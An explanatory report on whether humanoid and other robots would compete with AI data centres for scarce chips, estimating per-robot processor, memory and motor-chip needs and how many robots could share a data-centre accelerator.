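# Robots and AI accelerators competing for scarce chips

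## The argument that robots and AI will compete for chips

Robots and AI data centres both need semiconductor chips, and some factories supply both. A robot carries processors, memory, sensors and the chips that drive its motors. An AI data centre holds racks of AI accelerators, chips that companies such as Nvidia and Google design to train and run AI models. If robots become useful enough to sell in the millions or billions, their makers may have to bid against data centres for the same parts. Some researchers also expect robots to build chip factories one day, which would make chips for more robots. On that view, a chip shortage could slow the growth of both robots and AI.

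Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wants chips for both robots and AI. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a plan for the two companies to make their own chips in Austin, Texas. Carlson and Grush (2026) report in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* that the plant would make one type of chip mainly for cars, robotaxis and Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots, and a more powerful type for use in space by SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI. Musk expects xAI to take the vast majority of the output, and says that Tesla's existing suppliers cannot meet all its needs. Carlson and Grush also note that he has a history of over-promising and gave no timeline. The plan is still decent evidence that one large buyer is worried about supply. Whether that worry is justified depends on which chips are scarce.

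### From wafer to die

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin polished discs of silicon usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle. Machines lay a thin film of material on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, the reticle, and shrinks the pattern onto that layer. Etching turns the pattern into channels, and bombarding the silicon with ions can change how parts of it conduct, which creates transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing.

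The wafer then goes through the same steps again for the next layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made*, an introduction by the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML. The layers must line up to within nanometres. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so fabs keep their air about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside. The whole process has hundreds of steps and can take up to four months. Simple robots already carry the wafers between machines.

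Some companies, such as Intel and Samsung, both design and manufacture chips. Others, such as Nvidia, only design them and pay a contract manufacturer (a "foundry") to make them. The most important foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC. This matters for robots because companies with otherwise unrelated products can end up waiting for time on the same machines.

At the end, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. The number of dies varies widely with their size. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². The largest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure covers roughly 820 mm², a figure calculated from the sizes in TSMC's product description *CoWoS*. A wafer therefore holds at most 86 dies of the largest size. The real number is lower because rectangles don't fill a circle and some dies are defective. By the same calculation,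 a wafer could hold more than 17,000 small sensor chips of 4 mm² each.

The industry therefore measures fab capacity in wafers per month. A count of chips alone can be badly misleading, because a hundred of those 4 mm² sensor chips take about half as much silicon as one die of the largest size.

Wafers also differ in the manufacturing process used to make them. Manufacturers improve their processes in steps called process generations, or "nodes", and label each one in nanometres (nm), such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The label once referred to the size of a feature on the chip. *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (Wong and Plummer, 2023) explains that it is now mostly marketing. Labels from different companies don't match, and experts regard Intel's 10 nm process as roughly equal to TSMC's 7 nm. A lower number still means more transistors in the same area. Processors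 from the newest generations, 5 nm and below, are called leading-edge logic. Processes at about 28 nm and above are called mature.

Many mature chips are sensors, power chips and other parts that deal with the physical world, and these don't automatically get better when transistors shrink. Wong and Plummer call it a common misconception that mature chips are just old, cheap ones. These parts need specialised processes, which take engineers considerable effort to develop and qualify. Spare capacity for motor controllers is therefore of little use to a company that needs leading-edge processors, and a chip shortage is usually a shortage of a particular kind of chip.

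### What an AI accelerator is made of

Logic chips process information and memory chips store it. The main kind of working memory is DRAM, which holds data only while the power is on, as ASML's *The building blocks of technology* explains. Two forms of DRAM matter here.

LPDDR is a low-power form of DRAM suited to battery-powered devices such as phones and robots. Nvidia has also begun to put it in AI servers. Wccftech lists it among the parts of the company's Vera Rubin Superchip, which joins two accelerators to a general-purpose processor. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM dies that sits beside an accelerator and feeds it data very quickly.

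Nvidia's Rubin has two logic dies of the maximum printable size, with 336 billion transistors between them, according to the company. By the arithmetic above, one wafer could yield the logic for at most 43 Rubins. The two dies are surrounded by up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, in stacks of twelve memory dies.

Advanced packaging then joins these parts into one unit. Ordinary packaging puts a die on a small baseboard and connects it to the rest of the device, but it cannot provide enough connections between an accelerator's logic and its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, so that the connections are short and dense.

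An accelerator therefore depends on logic wafers, packaging and HBM, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks separately. TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. A shortage of any one input can hold up accelerator production even when the other two are plentiful. The same three memory companies make most of the world's other DRAM, so buyers of robot memory and buyers of accelerators may rely on the same supplier for different products.

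### The robot-fab loop

People build and run fabs today. If robots could do this work, their fabs would make chips for new robots and for AI accelerators, which run the AI that designs and controls the robots. The larger robot workforce would then build more fabs. Each cycle of this process, called the robot-fab loop, would add more robots, computing power and factories.

The loop interests people who study rapid AI progress because it would remove an old limit on growth, the supply of workers. A company can spend its profits on more machines, but each extra machine adds less when there are too few people to operate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that human-level AI and dextrous robots could extract materials, assemble more robots, build factories and power plants, and produce the chips that the AI runs on. Total output could then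 double many times over without waiting for human labour. They call this an industrial explosion, a term that Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also uses for robot factories that build more robot factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse are also concerned that a country that reinvests more of its output, or ignores environmental rules, could outgrow its rivals, which they think might shift power from democracies to authoritarian states.

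How much the loop matters depends on what else is speeding up. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, sorts forecasters into two camps. One camp expects AI to improve its own algorithms in a burst of progress lasting 3 to 12 months, with chips and robots becoming important afterwards. The other expects little from algorithms alone and thinks chip production and robot workers will drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. In the second camp's view, a lack of chips would slow the main source of growth. In the first camp's view, it would matter later, once there is plenty of machine intelligence but not enough machinery for it to direct. In both cases, the time needed to build the whole chain of power supply, fabs and robots limits the pace.

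The argument assumes that robots can do nearly any physical job. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that the general-purpose robots of the day were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. 80,000 Hours admits that economists remain sceptical of explosive growth, but replies that most of their arguments are really doubts about whether such robots are possible. The question about chips only arises if robots become good enough, so this section assumes that they do.

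### The argument in six premises

The case that a shortage of chips would act as a brake on the loop goes like this:

1. Each robot needs chips.
2. Some of those chips come from production lines that AI hardware also uses.
3. Those lines are full, and companies can expand them only slowly.
4. A large fleet of robots would take a large share of what the lines produce.
5. So one use displaces the other: more of these chips for robots means fewer for AI data centres, or the reverse.
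6. The displacement slows the robot-fab loop.

Each premise can fail separately, and one failure is enough to break the argument.

A robot needs some chips, but how many is less certain, because its maker can put less computing power in the body and have a data centre do part of the work over a network. This reduces the number of chips the robot needs but adds to the demand for accelerators.

Only a small share of a robot's chips might come from the same production lines as AI accelerators. If most are sensors and motor controllers made on mature processes, demand for accelerators hardly affects their supply. But a shortage of just one necessary component, such as memory, can still leave a robot unusable unless its designers find a substitute.

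Premise 3 depends on how much spare chipmaking capacity exists when factories are producing robots in large numbers. Memory chips are in short supply in 2026, as CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* describes, but nobody is trying to build a billion robots that year. New fabs take years to build, but a large robot fleet would too. Chipmakers would therefore have some time to respond if they foresee the demand and are confident in it.

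The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that the fleet has N robots, that each contains an amount c of some input (gigabytes of DRAM, for example, or square millimetres of leading-edge wafer), that the world produces Q of that input per year, and that manufacturers build the fleet over T years. Then the fleet takes this share of world output:

share = (N × c) / (Q × T)

Each input has its own c and Q, so the same fleet might need a trivial share of one input and more than the entire supply of another.

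Even a large share doesn't guarantee that robots and AI displace each other. Phones, laptops and cars need chips too, and if their buyers drop out when prices rise, robots and data centres could both grow.

Displacement alone doesn't establish the last premise. Chips might not be the slowest part of the loop. If fabs are short of lithography machines or electricity, a few more chips in robots won't speed anything up. The loop also uses chips in both robots and AI, so a chip that goes to a robot instead of a data centre stays in the loop, provided that the robot helps expand industry. Moving the chip slows the loop only if it would have contributed more in the data centre.

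### Thousands of robots or billions

In this argument, "robots" can mean two fleets of very different sizes. The first is the robots that would build a chip factory, or fab. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that building one of Tesla's giant factories takes about 2,000 people. A fab is a more complicated building than a car plant, but the comparison suggests a crew in the thousands. The second is the robots that might take over physical work across the economy. Denain and Rivière note that billions of people do such work, and a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which factories produce a billion robots a year, about ten times the number of cars made.

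If the first fleet has 5,000 robots and the economy-wide fleet has 5 billion, N in the formula is a million times larger for the economy-wide fleet. The share of chip output it uses is also a million times larger, provided the robots are alike and the building time is the same. Plausible estimates of the memory or processor in one robot differ by far less than a factor of a million.

The boundary between the fleets is a little blurred. A fab needs machines, chemicals and power, and if robots also make those, the loop depends on far more robots than one construction crew. The loop still wouldn't depend on the robots that cook, clean and stack shelves.

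It is easy to switch from one group of robots to another partway through the argument without noticing. The claim that robots would take a large share of chip output is most believable for billions of robots across the economy. But the claim that a shortage slows the loop seems most natural for the robots that build fabs, of which there may be only thousands. Connecting the two claims requires a further step, such as arguing that buyers of household robots might outbid fab builders for memory, or that robots of every kind might take so many chips that AI development slows down.

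## The chips inside a robot

The formula for a fleet's share of chip output multiplies the number of robots by c, the amount of a given input in each robot. It is easiest to estimate c for a humanoid, because Nvidia and Tesla have disclosed a fair amount about the computers they want to put in one. A humanoid is also fairly close to the worst case, because it has more motors than other common robots and its makers want it to run large AI models on board.

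In a humanoid robot, one or two processors do the AI computing, and a few dozen memory dies hold the models and data. Several hundred smaller chips run the motors, sensors and battery.

### The processor

Nvidia sells a ready-made robot computer called Jetson Thor. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists a top speed of 2,070 trillion operations per second, 128 GB of memory and a power limit of 130 watts. That speed is for calculations with 4-bit numbers, which are very imprecise. With 8-bit numbers it halves to 1,035 trillion, according to Peridio's specification page, *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor*. The module is about 9 by 10 cm, and a robot maker can set its power limit as low as 40 watts to save battery power.

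TSMC probably makes the chip on its 4 nm process, according to a supply-chain report in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 10-Year Boom from Humanoids*. That makes it leading-edge logic. The research firm TechInsights has taken the module apart, but its *Summary* (2025) of the teardown doesn't give the die's area. A range of 300 to 400 mm² is a guess. It would make Thor's die slightly smaller than that of Tesla's AI5, which seems about right for a slower chip made on an older process.

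Tesla designs its own processors. Its cars use one called AI4, and the next, AI5, will go into its Optimus robots. Musk had earlier promised AI5 for cars too, but in November 2026 he said they would stay on AI4 (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*). Tesla hopes to have AI5 in Optimus by about April 2027. It will also use the chip in its AI training clusters, so its robots and data centres will draw on the same supply of processors.

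News reports long disagreed about how AI5 would be made. In April, SamMobile (2026) wrote that Samsung and TSMC would both use 3 nm processes. Samsung has since confirmed that its version uses a 2 nm-class process, according to ArenaEV's *Tesla's AI5 chip design finalized and is ready to enter production*. TSMC's version could use either a 3 nm or a 2 nm-class process. The choice makes little difference to the chip budget, because both count as leading-edge.

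Die size matters more. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* puts AI5 at roughly half a reticle, based on Musk's earlier remarks. A full reticle is about 820 mm², so AI5 is about 410 mm². The two manufacturers' versions may differ slightly in size because they have to lay out the same design on different processes.

The speed of AI5 is less certain. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026) gives 2,000 to 2,500 trillion operations per second without stating the numerical precision, while Tom's Hardware notes that Tesla hasn't disclosed a peak speed. Musk usually compares AI5 with AI4 instead, and his multiples vary a lot. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026) reports that he expects ten times AI4's raw computing power, and up to 50 times its overall performance if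 Tesla's engineers design the chip and software together. EVWire's *Tesla AI5 taped out* quotes him saying one AI5 has about five times the useful computing power of two AI4s. That equals ten times one AI4, so ten is probably the best figure for the hardware alone.

EVWire also cites an estimate that the AI5 system could draw up to 800 watts under heavy load, or about 250 watts once Tesla has optimised it. That is a lot for a battery-powered robot. Even if the motors used nothing, a 2 kWh battery would last two and a half hours at 800 watts, or eight hours at 250 watts. Optimus will probably have to run the chip well below its limit.

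It isn't clear how many AI5s each robot will have. cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) describes a single-chip version, which Musk compares with Nvidia's older Hopper accelerators, and a two-chip version, which he compares with the newer Blackwell. One chip per robot seems the natural assumption given the power figures. Two is a reasonable upper estimate, since Tesla already puts two AI4s in a computer.

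SamMobile reports that Samsung will make the successor, AI6, on a 2 nm process in Taylor, Texas, and that TSMC will make a later version, AI6.5, on 2 nm in Arizona. Terafab's website lists Optimus as AI6's purpose. AI6's area, speed and power don't seem to be public, so the best available guess for its area is half a reticle, like its predecessor's.

| | Jetson Thor | AI5 | AI6 |
|---|---|---|---|
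| Manufacturer | TSMC | Samsung and TSMC | Samsung |
| Process | probably 4 nm | 2 nm class at Samsung, 2 or 3 nm at TSMC | 2 nm |
| Die area | 300 to 400 mm² (guess) | about 410 mm² | about 410 mm² (guess) |
| Trillion operations per second | 1,035 (8-bit) or 2,070 (4-bit) | 2,000 to 2,500 (unconfirmed) | unknown |
| Power | 40 to 130 W | 250 to 800 W (estimate) | unknown |
| Memory | 128 GB | 96 GB | 144 GB |
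| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 300 to 1,500 GB/s (estimate) | unknown |

### From die area to wafers

Dividing a wafer's 70,700 mm² by the area of one die overstates the number of dies, because the ones at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation subtracts them. For a die of area A in mm²:

whole dies per wafer ≈ 70,700 / A − 942 / √(2A)

The 942 is the wafer's circumference in millimetres. The formula gives about 197 dies per wafer for a die of 300 mm² (236 − 38, before rounding the terms) and about 143 for a die of 400 mm² (177 − 33, likewise).

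Some of these dies won't work. If defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the fraction of dies with no defect is e^(−D × A), with A now in square centimetres. If D is 0.1, a reasonable figure for a process the fab has had time to improve, 74% of the 300 mm² dies work and 67% of the 400 mm² dies do. That leaves about 146 and 96 good dies, so a wafer yields very roughly 100 to 150 working robot processors.

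By the same method, a wafer holds about 93 good AI5s. This number is sensitive to D, and new processes usually start with more defects. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre the count drops to about 61, and at 0.05 it rises to about 114. The formula also ignores that manufacturers can switch off the broken part of some faulty dies and sell them as slower chips. The estimate could plausibly be off by 50% in either direction, but a tenfold error is unlikely.

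Each robot therefore needs about 1% of a leading-edge wafer for its processor, or 2% if it has two. The two logic dies in Nvidia's Rubin accelerator cover about as much silicon as four AI5s, so a humanoid with one processor uses about a quarter as much logic silicon as an accelerator. This slightly understates how much wafer the accelerator needs, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one.

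### Why a robot needs so much memory

A robot that runs its AI model on board needs memory with enough capacity to hold the model and enough bandwidth to run it quickly. Memory can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

A robot's memory has to hold its AI model, which consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned during training. If each weight takes up one byte, a model with 50 billion weights needs 50 GB. Rounding the weights to 4 bits halves this but loses some accuracy. The memory also has to hold camera images, intermediate results and the rest of the robot's software. If the memory is too small, the robot must use a smaller model or keep fetching parts of the full one from much slower storage.

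Bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver per second. The processor itself has room for only a small part of the weights at any moment, so it has to fetch them from DRAM again each time it runs the model. This sets a limit:

runs per second ≤ bandwidth / size of the model

Peridio lists a bandwidth of 273 GB per second for Jetson Thor. At that rate, Thor can run a 50 GB model at most 5.5 times per second and a 5 GB model at most 55 times. A model that filled all 128 GB of its memory could run only about twice a second, which might be fast enough for planning what to cook but not for catching a falling plate. A designer may therefore want a small, fast model for movement and a large, slow one for planning, with both in memory at once.

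Some models get around the bandwidth limit by using only a fraction of their weights on each run, so the processor doesn't have to fetch the rest. Others do it by producing a whole series of movements in one run. Neither method reduces the memory capacity needed, because every weight still has to be stored.

Tesla originally planned 144 GB of memory for its AI5 chip and 216 GB for AI6. On 1 October 2026 Musk cut these to 72 GB and 144 GB to stretch a tight supply of memory over more robots, and a day later he raised AI5 to 96 GB. According to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026), he expected the cuts to have a negligible effect on performance because he thought bandwidth was more likely than capacity to limit Optimus, and Tesla was keeping the bandwidth as planned. He could be wrong, since Tesla made this judgement during design and nobody can test it until the robots are in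 production, as 박 (2026) points out in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB*.

Tesla could remove a third of the memory without losing bandwidth because bandwidth depends on the number of connections between the memory and the processor, and on the speed of each one. Tom's Hardware counted 12 memory packages around the first AI5 sample. If Tesla used 8 GB packages instead of 12 GB ones in the same 12 positions, the total would fall from 144 GB to 96 GB, but the connections would stay the same.

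AI5's memory bandwidth is uncertain. Tom's Hardware thought the 12 packages looked like graphics memory and estimated between 768 and 1,536 GB per second over 384 connections. Musk has since described the memory as LPDDR5, which is slower. At LPDDR5's standard top speed of 6.4 gigabits per second per connection, 384 connections would carry only about 307 GB per second, though Tesla may have more connections. Depending on which estimate is right, AI5 could read through its full 96 GB between 3 and 16 times a second.

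### How many gigabytes per robot

The memory maker Micron has a much higher estimate. Its finance chief told investors that each humanoid will need over 200 GB of DRAM and several terabytes of flash, which keeps data when the power is off. TechRadar's *'Robots could need 200GB+ of DRAM'* dates the forecast to 2030, and cnBeta stresses that it isn't a specification of Optimus. A robot with two AI5s of 96 GB each would have 192 GB, close to Micron's DRAM figure.

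Micron's other statements about how much memory humanoids need vary widely. In the Micron article *The rise of smarter robots and why memory is becoming their superpower*, Vorhies puts a typical humanoid at 16 to 128 GB of LPDDR and 1 to 4 terabytes of flash. In March 2026, the company's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that humanoids would need a computer comparable to a highly autonomous car's. Such a car needs over 300 GB of memory, according to PC Gamer's *Forget about PCs or LLMs, Micron says driverless cars and humanoid bots*, while the average car today has about 16 GB.

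Micron sells memory, so a forecast that robots will need a lot of it is good news for its shareholders. *Micron develops robot memory as Samsung, SK Hynix target physical AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that all three big memory makers are developing products for robots. Tesla's plans are better evidence than Micron's forecast, since Tesla has to pay for the memory. They support a figure of around 100 to 150 GB for the next few years, which is still much more than a phone has. 박 compares AI6's 144 GB with the 12 or 16 GB in Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra.

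By contrast, 박 reports that the market research firm Counterpoint expects the computers in all the world's humanoids to need 172,000 terabits of DRAM in 2030, about 20 times as much as in 2026. That is 21.5 million GB, enough for only about 150,000 humanoids at 144 GB each. Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped in 2027. Counterpoint must therefore expect slow sales, much less memory per robot than Tesla is planning, or both.

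Recent DRAM stores very roughly 0.35 gigabits per square millimetre. This density is an assumption, and it varies between manufacturers and improves with each generation. At that density, a robot's memory would cover about 2,200 mm² of silicon for 96 GB (768 gigabits), 3,300 mm² for 144 GB, and 4,600 mm² for 200 GB.

The memory therefore takes up about three times as much wafer area as the processor. Before any losses, 96 GB takes about 3% of a DRAM wafer, while an AI5 takes about 1% of a logic wafer. Three robots with AI5 have as much memory as one Rubin accelerator, 288 GB, although the Rubin uses HBM and the robots use LPDDR.

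Gigabytes are a more useful measure here than dollars, because memory prices change so much. EconoTimes reports that Musk said higher memory and storage prices have doubled the cost of manufacturing AI4, a computer Tesla has been making for years.

### Motors, sensors and battery

The remaining chips are small, cheap and numerous, and most of them drive motors. A typical motor in a robot joint has three sets of wire coils, and a circuit switches current between them to make the motor turn. Each set needs two transistors, one to connect it to the battery's positive side and one to the negative side, so each motor needs six. Unlike the billions of tiny transistors on a processor, each of these power transistors is usually a chip of its own, because it has to carry a large current without overheating.

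Other chips control the six transistors. A microcontroller, a small and simple computer on one chip, calculates when to switch them. A gate driver turns its weak signals into pulses strong enough to switch the transistors. An encoder, or position sensor, measures the angle of the joint, and current sensors measure how hard the motor is working. *Humanoid robotics* (Belančić, 2025), a product presentation from the German chipmaker Infineon, lists all these parts for sale.

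As a rule of thumb, each motor has 11 chips: six transistors, two current sensors, a microcontroller, a gate driver and an encoder. Some joints have a second encoder on the far side of the gears, which adds a chip. Other designs use fewer chips, because one microcontroller can sometimes run two motors, and Infineon and others sell parts that combine a microcontroller and gate driver, or several transistors, in one package.

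The number of motors depends mainly on the hands. Denain and Rivière say a humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears between a motor and its joint. Their estimates of world supply imply that their basic model has 22: 6 planetary gears for joints that bear a lot of weight, 4 of a type common in elbows, and 12 compact ones for tight spaces such as wrists. This model has simple hands, and they say dexterous hands could triple the number, which would make 66. All About Industries' *How Infineon powers the joints of humanoid robots with GaN* gives a similar figure from Infineon, reporting that modern humanoids often have up to 70 motorised joints.

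Optimus may have more motors. Denain and Rivière write that the current generation has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. Taken literally, two such hands on their basic body would need about 120 motors. Most of those would be tiny, with small chips to match, and many of the jobs robots are likely to do first, such as moving boxes in a warehouse, don't require such good hands. Fifty motors per robot seems a fair middle estimate. At 11 chips per motor, that is 550 chips, of which 300 are power transistors.

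Any total for the silicon in these chips is a guess. Belančić lists transistor packages from 4 mm² to over 150 mm², and the die inside is smaller than its package. If the six transistors of an average motor take 30 mm² of silicon and the other five chips take 20 mm², 50 motors need about 2,500 mm², roughly as much as the memory. Almost all of this silicon comes from mature processes, so its area can't meaningfully be added to the processor's.

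Some of these transistors won't be silicon. Infineon is promoting gallium nitride, which can switch faster while wasting less energy. In a test by the company, a gallium nitride motor drive switching 100,000 times a second was 96% efficient, compared with 89% for a drive switching 20,000 times a second, and the motor ran 13 °C cooler. That makes the material attractive for an elbow, which has little room for a large motor or a cooling system. But Infineon managers told All About Industries that silicon would remain better value for many joints, and that the change would come slowly in the most heavily loaded ones.

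A humanoid needs fewer sensors outside its joints. Denain and Rivière calculate that a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the seven billion cameras made annually. That is fewer than seven cameras per robot, each containing an image sensor chip. Jetson Thor can connect to more than 20 cameras, according to Peridio, so some designs may have many more. Belančić also lists radar, microphones and sensors that measure distance by timing reflected light. A robot needs at least one motion sensor as well, which measures acceleration and rotation to help it balance.

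The battery needs chips to monitor its cells. Infineon sells one that monitors up to 12 cells and another that monitors up to 18. A 48-volt battery has about 13 cells in series, so one 18-cell chip would be enough. A few more chips handle charging, voltage conversion, wireless connections and security, but they hardly change the total.

Infineon estimates that a humanoid contains about $500 of semiconductors, according to Silicon Saxony's *Infineon accelerates deployment of robots with improved safety and security features*. All About Industries reports that this figure excludes the central AI processors and covers the chips Infineon could supply. It also reports that motor control makes up almost half of the robot's whole chip bill. If the same proportion holds within the $500, a robot with 50 motors has about $5 of chips per motor, which is believable for a handful of transistors, sensors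 and a microcontroller.

Like Micron, Infineon has an interest in large figures. Mildenberger and Burger report that its chief executive, Jochen Hanebeck, has said chips for humanoids could become a growth market like the one for AI data centres. The company also expects the $500 to rise as robots become more capable. The figure could be too low, since it leaves out chips Infineon doesn't sell, such as DRAM and ordinary camera chips. But competition could push it down. Denain and Rivière note that Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and prices that low leave less money for parts.

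### Arms, quadrupeds and drones

Simpler robots need far fewer chips for their motors. A typical factory arm has six joints, which by the same rule of thumb means about 66 motor chips. For memory, Vorhies lists 8 to 64 GB of standard computer DRAM and 4 to 16 GB of low-power DRAM. An arm that repeats the same weld all day doesn't need a large AI model, and because it is bolted to the floor, it can use a computer in a nearby cabinet, where battery life isn't a concern.

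A quadruped, or four-legged robot, usually has three motors per leg, or 12 in total. Denain and Rivière's supply figures also imply 12 reducers, and about half as many high-resolution encoders as in a humanoid. The motors therefore need around 132 chips. Entry-level models now cost about $1,600, which leaves little money for a processor like AI5 with 96 GB of memory.

Most small drones have four propeller motors and so need 24 power transistors. Because the motors turn propellers instead of positioning a joint, many drones need no encoders. The remaining chips are in a small flight computer, a motion sensor and a camera or two. Denain and Rivière mention chips as a possible limit on drone production, but at a scale of hundreds of millions of drones a year.

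These comparisons can mislead, though, because the processor and memory a robot needs depend on its tasks rather than its number of limbs. A pair of arms on wheels that could tidy any kitchen might run the same AI model as a humanoid, with the same AI5 and 96 GB of memory. It would save on leg motors, which are the cheap part. Vorhies's figures for wheeled mobile robots reach 64 GB, half the maximum for humanoids. So a fleet of robots with simple bodies would use few leading-edge chips only if their jobs were also simple, or if a data centre did most of their computing.

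### The chip budget of one humanoid

The central case in the table is a robot with one AI5 and 50 motors. The low case is a humanoid with simple hands and little memory. The high case has two processors, Micron's 200 GB and Infineon's 70 joints. Wafer figures for logic assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and those for DRAM assume 0.35 gigabits per square millimetre with no losses. The camera counts in the low and central cases and all the figures for other sensors are guesses.

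| Per robot | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge processors | 1 die of 300 mm² | 1 die of 410 mm² | 2 dies of 410 mm² |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| DRAM | 16 GB | 96 GB (144 GB with AI6) | 200 GB |
| DRAM silicon | 370 mm² | 2,200 mm² (3,300 mm² with AI6) | 4,600 mm² |
| DRAM wafers | 0.005 | 0.031 (0.047 with AI6) | 0.065 |
| Flash storage | 128 GB | 1 TB | 4 TB |
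| Motors | 22 | 50 | 70 |
| Power transistors | 132 | 300 | 420 |
| Microcontrollers for motors | 22 | 50 | 70 |
| Gate drivers | 22 | 50 | 70 |
| Encoders and current sensors | 66 | 150 | 210 |
| Silicon for motor chips, mostly mature | 1,100 mm² | 2,500 mm² | 3,500 mm² |
| Cameras | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Depth, motion and sound sensors | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of chips of the kinds Infineon sells | under $500 | about $500 | over $500 |

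## Computing done for robots in data centres

The chip budget above covers only the chips a robot carries. A robot can also send its camera images over a network to an accelerator in a data centre and get instructions back. That saves battery power and lets the robot use larger models, but the instructions arrive late. How much of its computing a robot can offload depends mostly on how much delay it can tolerate.

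### Fast control on board

In *Introducing Helix 02*, the American company Figure describes three layers of software in its humanoid robots. The lowest is a neural network with 10 million weights that keeps the robot balanced and adjusts its joints 1,000 times a second, or once every millisecond. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, assume that even a Wi-Fi 7 connection adds 2.5 milliseconds in each direction, so a remote computer's answer would arrive several adjustments too late.

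The middle layer runs 200 times a second, turning camera images and touch data into target positions for the joints. Figure's *Helix* describes the previous version, in which this layer had 80 million weights and the planner above it had 7 billion. The planner interpreted the scene and the user's commands seven to nine times a second. If the sizes haven't changed much, the two fast layers contain just over 1% of the weights.

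Figure also runs the planner on board, on two low-power graphics processors in each robot. So a planner of this size doesn't have to be in a data centre, but running it on board uses the robot's power. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) states that the computers in an earlier Figure robot accounted for up to half of its power use.

### Slower decisions over a network

Google's first Gemini Robotics model split its computing between a data centre and the robot. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a large model in the data centre interpreted the images and answered in under 160 milliseconds, and a smaller decoder on the robot turned the answer into movements. The whole process took about 250 milliseconds, yet the robot made 50 movements a second.

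The robot could keep moving while it waited for the next answer from the data centre because each answer contained a series of movements, known as an action chunk. At 50 movements a second, a robot makes 12 or 13 during a 250-millisecond wait, so each chunk must contain more than that. The drawback is that the robot acts on an old picture. If someone moves a cup during that quarter of a second, the robot reaches for where the cup used to be.

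The size of Google's cloud model doesn't seem to be public, but *π0.7* (2026) describes a comparable one from the American company Physical Intelligence. It builds on a language model with 4 billion weights and runs on one Nvidia H100 accelerator, which takes 38 to 127 milliseconds per call. A second model, with 14 billion weights, can draw pictures of what the robot should achieve next. Drawing them takes longer, so the robot keeps working meanwhile.

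Google now offers a planner that developers can use through its online services, and a separate action model, On-Device 2, for robots that must work without a network (Parada 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

General-purpose chatbots may do some of the planning too. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and that Musk expects xAI's Grok to direct Optimus. Anthropic found that such models still can't control a humanoid without a separately trained controller, but that newer ones are much better at directing one. A humanoid could therefore compute its leg movements on board and still use a data centre regularly.

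### How many robots can share an accelerator

If one accelerator serves k robots, a fleet of N robots needs N/k accelerators. The table below shows the results for 10 million robots. The last column gives each robot's share of the 192 GB of HBM in Nvidia's B100 accelerator.

| Robots per accelerator (k) | Accelerators for 10 million robots | HBM per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 19 GB |
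| 100 | 100,000 | 1.9 GB |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.19 GB |

The value of k depends on how fast the accelerator is and how often the robots need it:

k = (c × u) / (f × a)

Here c is the number of calls the accelerator can complete per second, and u is the share of that capacity it can use before queues make answers late. Each working robot makes f calls per second, and a is the share of the fleet working at the busiest time.

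Jiang and colleagues calculate that a B100 could run an action model with 2.7 billion weights 314 times a second. Good software reaches perhaps three quarters of this theoretical limit, or 235 calls a second. Suppose u is 0.7, which is a guess, and each robot makes two calls a second. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot could work 20 hours a day, so if the breaks are staggered, a is 0.83. Then k is 235 × 0.7 / (2 × 0.83), or about 100.

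For a larger model, with 81 billion weights, the theoretical limit falls to 9.6 calls a second and k falls to about 3. For household robots that work a couple of hours a day, with only a tenth of them busy at any moment, the small model gives a much higher k of about 800. But if every household wants its kitchen cleaned after dinner, a is much higher, and using idle capacity in another time zone adds delay.

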